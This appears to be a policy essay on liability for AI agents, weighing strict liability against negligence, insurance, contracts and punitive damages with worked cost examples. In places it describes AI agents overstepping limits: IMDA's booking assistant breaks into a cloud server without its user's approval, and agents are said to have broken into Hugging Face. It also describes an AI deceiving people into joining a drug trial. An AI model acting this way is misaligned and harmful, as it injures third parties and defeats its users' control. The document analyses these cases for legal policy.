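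The expiry date is useful even if nobody reads the register, as long as the system that grants access enforces the date. But if the clerk can renew all 300 of the company's agents with one click, she will probably do so every time.

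## Does liability work when nobody foresaw the harm?

A complete record of who authorised the clamps helps the builder only after his scaffold has collapsed. Liability could have helped him sooner if the prospect of paying damages had made the company more careful.

Suppose the company's purchasing agents have a 2 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that does $10 million of harm. The company could test the agents and check unusual orders for $100,000 a year, which would cut the chance to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm, or the chance of an accident times the harm it does, would fall from $200,000 to $50,000 a year. The precautions are worth taking because they cost $100,000 and prevent $150,000 of expected harm.

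### What carelessness costs the company

Under strict liability, the company pays for every accident. It expects to pay $200,000 a year without precautions and $150,000 with them, including the cost of the precautions, so it takes them. Under negligence, a careful company owes victims nothing and pays only the $100,000 for precautions. Carelessness would cost it $200,000 if victims could always prove it was careless, so the company takes precautions under this rule too.

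Opacity can weaken a company's incentive to take care under negligence. If victims can prove carelessness in only 40 per cent of cases, because nobody can reconstruct why the agent acted as it did, a careless company expects to pay $80,000 in damages, which is less than the precautions cost. In this example, negligence gives the company a financial reason to take precautions only if victims can prove carelessness more than half the time. Better logs could therefore make the company more careful without any change in the liability rule.

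A company may also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell showed that someone with $30,000 treats a possible judgment of $100,000 as if it were one of $30,000. If the woman's company has assets of $2 million, it won't take precautions costing $100,000, because they reduce the damages it expects to pay under strict liability by only $30,000, from $40,000 to $10,000.

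| Rule and circumstances | Yearly cost without precautions | Yearly cost with precautions | Takes precautions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, ample assets | $200,000 | $150,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, ample assets, always provable | $200,000 | $100,000 | Yes |
| Negligence, ample assets, provable in 40% of cases | $80,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Strict liability, assets of $2 million | $40,000 | $110,000 | No |
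| Negligence, assets of $2 million, always provable | $40,000 | $100,000 | No |

Shavell found that the problem is milder under negligence, because a company that takes care escapes liability altogether. In this example the company takes precautions under negligence once it has $5 million to lose, but under strict liability only once it has about $6.7 million. The advantage of negligence depends on whether victims can prove carelessness. If *p* is the chance of an accident without precautions, *r* the chance with them, *A* the company's assets and *q* the share of cases in which victims can prove carelessness, precautions reduce the company's expected liability by (*p* − *r*)*A* under strict liability and by *qpA* under negligence. Strict liability therefore gives the stronger incentive whenever *q* is below 1 − *r*/*p*, which is 75 per cent here.

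Shavell assumed that precautions take effort rather than money. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* reverses his ranking of the two rules when precautions cost money, because a company that can't pay its victims in full buys precautions partly with money the victims would otherwise have received. The effect is small when accidents are rare. If a company with $2 million spends $100,000 on precautions, it has $100,000 less to pay victims after an accident, but with a 0.5 per cent chance of an accident each year, this saves it only $500 a year on average.

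Owners have some choice over how much a company has to lose. They can pay out its profits as dividends, or put the risky work into a separate company or A-corp with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found evidence in 1990 that American firms had moved hazardous work into small companies to put fewer assets at risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) cites their study, among others, as strong evidence that judgment-proof firms take more environmental risk.

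### Harms that nobody can name in advance

The company can do this arithmetic only if it knows the risk. If the director thinks accidents are a tenth as likely as they are, he expects precautions to save $15,000 a year under strict liability, and he won't buy them however much money the company has. Similarly, psychological research that Grote and colleagues discuss found that holding people accountable reduced biases in their decisions only if they understood those biases.

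But a company can guard against harms it doesn't foresee. The director had never thought about safety certificates, yet he could have required a person to approve every new supplier, or paid for a monitor that flagged any order a careful buyer would question. Strict liability rewards general precautions like these, because the company saves money whichever kind of accident they prevent.

Negligence rewards them less reliably. As *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* explains, the injured person has to identify a reasonable step, other than not using the AI system at all, that would have prevented the injury. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil compares this to a car accident. A court asks whether the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether he needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the danger to other people.

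The choice between strict liability and negligence matters most when no known precaution would help. Suppose the chance of an accident stays at 2 per cent whatever a company does, and AI agents save it $150,000 a year compared with human buyers. Under strict liability, the company expects to pay $200,000 in damages, so it goes back to human buyers. Under negligence, it owes nothing because it has done nothing wrong, so it keeps the agents even though the expected harm exceeds the savings. If the agents saved $300,000, the company would keep them under either rule, and strict liability would change only who bore the loss.

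If the company had $2 million in assets, it would keep using the agents under strict liability as long as they saved it more than $40,000. A small company can therefore keep using a system that a richer one would give up, even though the danger to the builder is the same.

Strict liability might also encourage companies to look for precautions that don't exist yet. Weil doubts this will produce enough safety research, because rivals can use a discovery that one company paid for.

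### Alice's booking agent

An accident that surprised everybody may still count as foreseeable under the tests that courts use. *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes an example that IMDA asked more than 20 lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives to consider. A woman called Alice tells her AI assistant to book a popular class as soon as places open at midnight. She has told it to ask before any sensitive or high-impact action.

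Alice's assistant needs a document with her personal details, but the cloud company that stores it is down for maintenance, so the assistant breaks into the company's servers. The break-in prolongs the outage and exposes other customers' documents, and thieves use some of them to steal people's identities. According to its recorded reasoning, the assistant considered this a high-impact action and would normally have asked Alice, but she was asleep and the class might have filled up.

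The cloud company and its customers must first show that somebody owed them a duty of care. In Singapore, this requires foreseeable damage and a close enough relationship between the parties. The firm that sold Alice the assistant had no dealings with the cloud company, and a duty to everyone an assistant might harm would extend to anyone in the world. But firms that build agents intend many people to use them, and people expect these firms to fix security faults.

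Next they must show that someone fell short of that duty. The group considered what each party controlled.

- The model's developer could have trained it to follow instructions and refuse illegal acts, and disclosed the weaknesses that remained.
- The maker of the browser tool supplied software that clicked wherever the model told it to. The tool worked properly, though its maker might have blocked websites known to be harmful.
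- The assistant's seller could have tested whether it obeyed Alice's kind of instruction. Its terms warned that the assistant might act unexpectedly and made users responsible for whatever it did.
- Alice had told the assistant to ask first. She could have stayed up to watch it, but then she could have booked the class herself.

Everyone may have taken reasonable care, in which case nobody is liable for negligence. If someone was careless, the claimants must still prove that the carelessness caused the break-in, which may have resulted from the model's training, the seller's design and Alice's instructions together. Going by the recorded reasoning, a better instruction from Alice would have made no difference, but such records can be misleading.

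Finally, the loss must be of a foreseeable type, but the exact way it happens doesn't have to be foreseeable. A company that uses a trading agent can foresee that the agent may lose people money, so the company may be liable if the agent causes losses by stealing from other users' accounts, even though nobody expected theft. In Alice's case, some of the group thought that breaking into a server was too abnormal an escalation from booking a class. Others replied that everybody knows agents behave unpredictably, so those who build and use them accept the risk.

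That reply goes too far if it makes every possible loss foreseeable. Still, what counts as foreseeable changes as incidents are reported, and IMDA published the paper two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

The clamps are an easier case because a scaffolding seller can foresee that unsafe parts will injure people, even if it never imagined that software would choose them to save money. So although California's AB 316 allows evidence that the director was surprised, that evidence may not help the company much.

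IMDA's longer list of parties also includes platforms, on which other firms build agents, and deployers such as the woman's company. Model developers can change how an agent tends to behave but know little about where it will work. Deployers know the work, though they can't change the model. Some of the group therefore expected developers to guard against general faults and deployers to guard against the dangers of their own business, which would have made the wholesaler responsible for asking for certificates.

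### What the contracts say

Contracts often determine who finally bears the loss, but they can't take away the builder's claim, because he never agreed to the provider's terms. The woman's company is bound by those terms. If they make the customer solely responsible for what the agents do, the company can't pass on any of the damages, even if the fault was in the model.

Softer contract terms may make little difference, because commercial software contracts commonly cap the supplier's liability at a year's fees. If the company pays $400,000 a year for its agents, it could recover at most that amount from the supplier toward a $10 million judgment.

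Caps can also weaken the provider's incentive to improve safety. Suppose the provider has 1,000 such customers, and a change to the model would cut each customer's yearly chance of an accident from 2 to 0.5 per cent. The change would prevent $150 million of expected harm a year, but the provider would save only $6 million in payments to customers. It would have no financial reason to spend more than $6 million a year on it unless victims could sue the provider directly or customers left.

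Some providers promise an indemnity, meaning they will pay certain claims against their customers. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) cites Microsoft's 2023 commitment as an example. That commitment covers claims that the output of Microsoft's AI infringes copyright, so it would not help a company that had sold unsafe clamps.

IMDA's group worried that every firm in the chain would disclaim responsibility, leaving the user with all the risk. Singapore and other countries limit disclaimers in some contracts. A large buyer may also be able to negotiate, but a wholesaler that rents agents on standard terms probably can't.

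### What insurers will cover

Trout cites an estimate that liability insurers pay 90 per cent of the money people receive for civil wrongs. Many business policies did not mention AI, which left room to argue that they covered it. For policies from January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, offered optional clauses that exclude claims arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies.

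If the company's policy contained such a clause, its insurer might argue that the builder's injury arose from an AI decision, while the company would answer that it arose from bad metal. Until a court settled the question, the builder might be able to collect only from the company's own assets.

*Acting with AI* (2026) notes that other insurers, including Munich Re and its subsidiary HSB, have introduced insurance for AI liability. According to the paper, existing kinds of policy will probably cover some harms. For example, professional liability insurance would cover bad advice. But an agent that drifts from its task on its own may need special cover.

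Insurers have good reason to be cautious, because one fault can affect many customers at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 wholesalers, each with a 2 per cent chance per year of a $10 million accident. If the accidents are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 a year and will rarely have more than 35, so $350 million would nearly always be enough. If every wholesaler rents the same model and a single fault causes all the accidents, most years will have none, but one year in fifty will have 1,000, and the insurer would need $10 billion to cover that year.

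It must also set a price without much history. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* proposes estimating losses from records of how an agent behaves, where it works and what its customers could lose. This seems sensible for frequent small losses, but it is harder to do for rare, serious ones, because an agent may work for years before it meets the situation in which it causes them.

### Making insurance compulsory

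A company with few assets has little reason to buy insurance voluntarily, since most of the premium would pay for losses it could escape through insolvency. Governments can require insurance, as they do for drivers. If the woman's company had to insure for $10 million, a fair premium would be $200,000 a year without precautions and $50,000 with them. The company would spend $100,000 on precautions to save $150,000 in premiums, however small its assets.

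This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company is careful. If it can't, it must charge the same premium either way, and the company saves nothing by taking precautions. Compulsory insurance could then make things worse. Under strict liability, an uninsured company with $8 million at stake would take the precautions because they would reduce its expected damages by $120,000, but full insurance would remove that reason. According to Shavell, the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently because it feared this effect.

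AI agents may be easier to check than people. In Shavell's example, an insurer can't easily observe how well a power company trains its operators. But an insurer could run an AI purchasing agent on 1,000 test orders, or plant harmful orders among the real ones. It would have to repeat the tests whenever the provider updated the model.

Insurers have a mixed record of making their customers safer. American car insurers jointly fund an institute that tests how well cars protect people in crashes. In other industries, insurers have underpriced risk to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply only on paper and hide information that could be used against them. Trout therefore rejects a broad insurance requirement for AI. He would require only a few leading developers to insure, and only against catastrophic risks, preferably through a single insurer that they own together. A developer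 could not meet the requirement with an insurer of its own. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it did not fund the research.

Lawmakers could instead require a minimum level of assets. Shavell objects that this shuts out companies that could pay for the harm they are likely to do. For example, the owner of a chemical plant might easily be able to pay its expected losses of $100,000 but not a worst case of several million. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that requiring insurance can also keep out companies with few assets.

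### Disasters too large to insure

The nuclear industry offers one model for losses that no single company could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the operator of an American nuclear plant must buy private insurance, currently $500 million for a large site. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, bringing the total to about $16 billion. The Act caps the industry's liability at that total, which *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes as the most insurance available to the industry. European countries that follow the Paris Convention have a similar arrangement, with at least €700 million of private insurance, €500 million from the country concerned and €300 million from the member states together (*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, 2026).

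When operators share the cost of an accident, each has a reason to care about the others' safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, nuclear operators founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. AI developers could form a similar pool, but they would have to agree on what it covered. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". Instruments can detect a release of radiation, but the purchase of the clamps is harder to classify because it was partly the agent's mistake and partly the director's.

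Weil opposes capping liability for AI because, once damages reach the cap, a developer has no further financial reason to make a disaster smaller. He thinks the nuclear cap makes sense only as a way to compensate victims, and points out that nuclear regulators at least know how to make a plant safe.

But bankruptcy limits what a developer can pay even if the law doesn't, and nobody can sue after human extinction. Weil would therefore make developers pay in advance, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. These would apply when an AI system caused modest harm in a way that revealed a risk of something far worse. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer severe side effects. The developer would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a system that deceives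 people might cause a catastrophe.

Whether the method works depends on how many such warnings come before each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, and a developer and its insurers can pay at most $50 billion. If there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, each one needs to cost the developer $10 billion, which it can pay. If there are only ten, each would need to cost $1 trillion, but the developer would pay only $50 billion each time and so bear a twentieth of the risk.

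Weil accepts this limit. He also accepts that developers might learn to prevent the smaller harms that serve as warnings without preventing the catastrophe, for instance by training AI systems out of clumsy deception but not skilful deception. He would reduce this problem by basing the punishment on how closely the smaller harm is linked to the larger risk. A court would have to estimate that link, which researchers can't yet do with any confidence.

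American law would have to change as well. Courts award punitive damages for malice or recklessness, not for ordinary carelessness, and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. The Supreme Court has said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will be constitutional. The Hugging Face break-in would be a natural test for Weil's idea, because the direct damage seems to have been small compared with what agents of that kind might do, but under the Court's guideline the punitive damages would have been small too.

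Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think liability should mostly fill gaps until regulators have proper rules for advanced AI. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers put other people at risk. For disasters with few warnings, however, he says governments may need to approve AI systems before release.

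### The case against strict liability

Strict liability can stop people from using a system that does more good than harm. Suppose no precaution would help and the agents create $300,000 of value a year. The company keeps $180,000 of this, and its customers receive the rest through lower prices. The company expects to pay $200,000 a year in damages, so it gives up the agents, although they do $100,000 more good than harm. Weil replies that the customers should be willing to pay higher prices. An increase worth $20,000 a year would be enough here, but the company might lose business if its rivals did not raise their prices too.

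The rule may also favour human workers even when they are more dangerous than the agents. If human buyers had a 3 per cent chance of causing the same accident, and victims could prove negligence half the time, the company would expect to pay $150,000 in damages. Under strict liability it would expect to pay $200,000 for the agents, so it would keep the human buyers and accept a higher risk of an accident. A legislature could avoid this by applying the same rule to agents and human workers, as strict liability for defective goods already does.

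Some members of IMDA's group objected that strict liability treats a company that tested its agents like one that didn't. Both are liable once an accident happens, but the careful company in the first example expects to pay damages a quarter as often. The members also feared that users would become careless if others always paid. Courts can limit that by reducing the damages of a user who contributed to her own loss, although this would not protect a stranger like the builder.

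Small companies are a more serious concern. In the early 2000s, Texas began requiring oil and gas producers to post bonds or other financial security. The economist Judson Boomhower found that the producers who left the market were mostly small and more likely than the others to have poor environmental records, and that pollution fell sharply. This is good evidence that some small firms had survived by leaving their costs to other people. It is weaker evidence about AI, because oil producers knew how to seal a well, while a small wholesaler may not know how to make a model safer.

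*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) recounts how American courts in the mid-twentieth century made manufacturers strictly liable for defective products because customers had such difficulty proving negligence. For faulty designs and warnings, the rule has since moved back towards negligence, so a victim usually has to show that a better design was possible. A victim of an opaque AI system might have the same trouble. The paper presents liability without any proof of fault as a workable alternative.

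A legislature could compromise by limiting strict liability to dangerous uses, or by making one company in the chain pay the victim first and then recover money from the others. It could also keep negligence but presume that the company was careless unless it proves otherwise. Suppose a careless company would fail to clear itself in 90 per cent of cases, and a careful one in 20 per cent. Being careless would cost the company $180,000 a year, and being careful would cost $110,000, including the precautions. The company would therefore take the precautions, and would usually pay nothing if an accident happened anyway. It would also have good reason to keep its logs, since it would have to prove it was careful.

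### Evidence from claims and accidents

Several numbers in these examples can be measured. Insurers know how often claimants fail for lack of proof and how much of each judgment goes unpaid, but they seldom publish these figures, and settlements are usually confidential. Some American states have made insurers report closed medical malpractice claims. A similar requirement for AI claims would show whether the share of cases in which victims prove carelessness is closer to 40 or 75 per cent, and therefore which liability rule gives companies the stronger incentive.

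Europe may provide a direct test of liability for unforeseen harm. Both the old and the new product liability directives let countries decide whether to excuse manufacturers for defects that nobody could have discovered at the time. Under the old directive, most countries excused them, but Finland and Luxembourg did not. If manufacturers tested AI products more thoroughly for countries without this excuse, or withheld them there, that would be evidence that liability affects behaviour even when the particular harm is unknown. The comparison would be difficult, because many products are the same across Europe and the countries without the excuse may be small.

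Comparing accident rates requires data from many companies. If 1,000 wholesalers took precautions and 1,000 didn't, the example's figures imply about 5 accidents a year in the first group and 20 in the second, a difference too large to attribute to chance. With 100 in each group, there would probably be two or three accidents in total, too few to show a difference reliably. Researchers could learn sooner by recording what companies do after a change in the law, such as how often they test their agents, how many new suppliers a person approves, and which jobs they give back to people.
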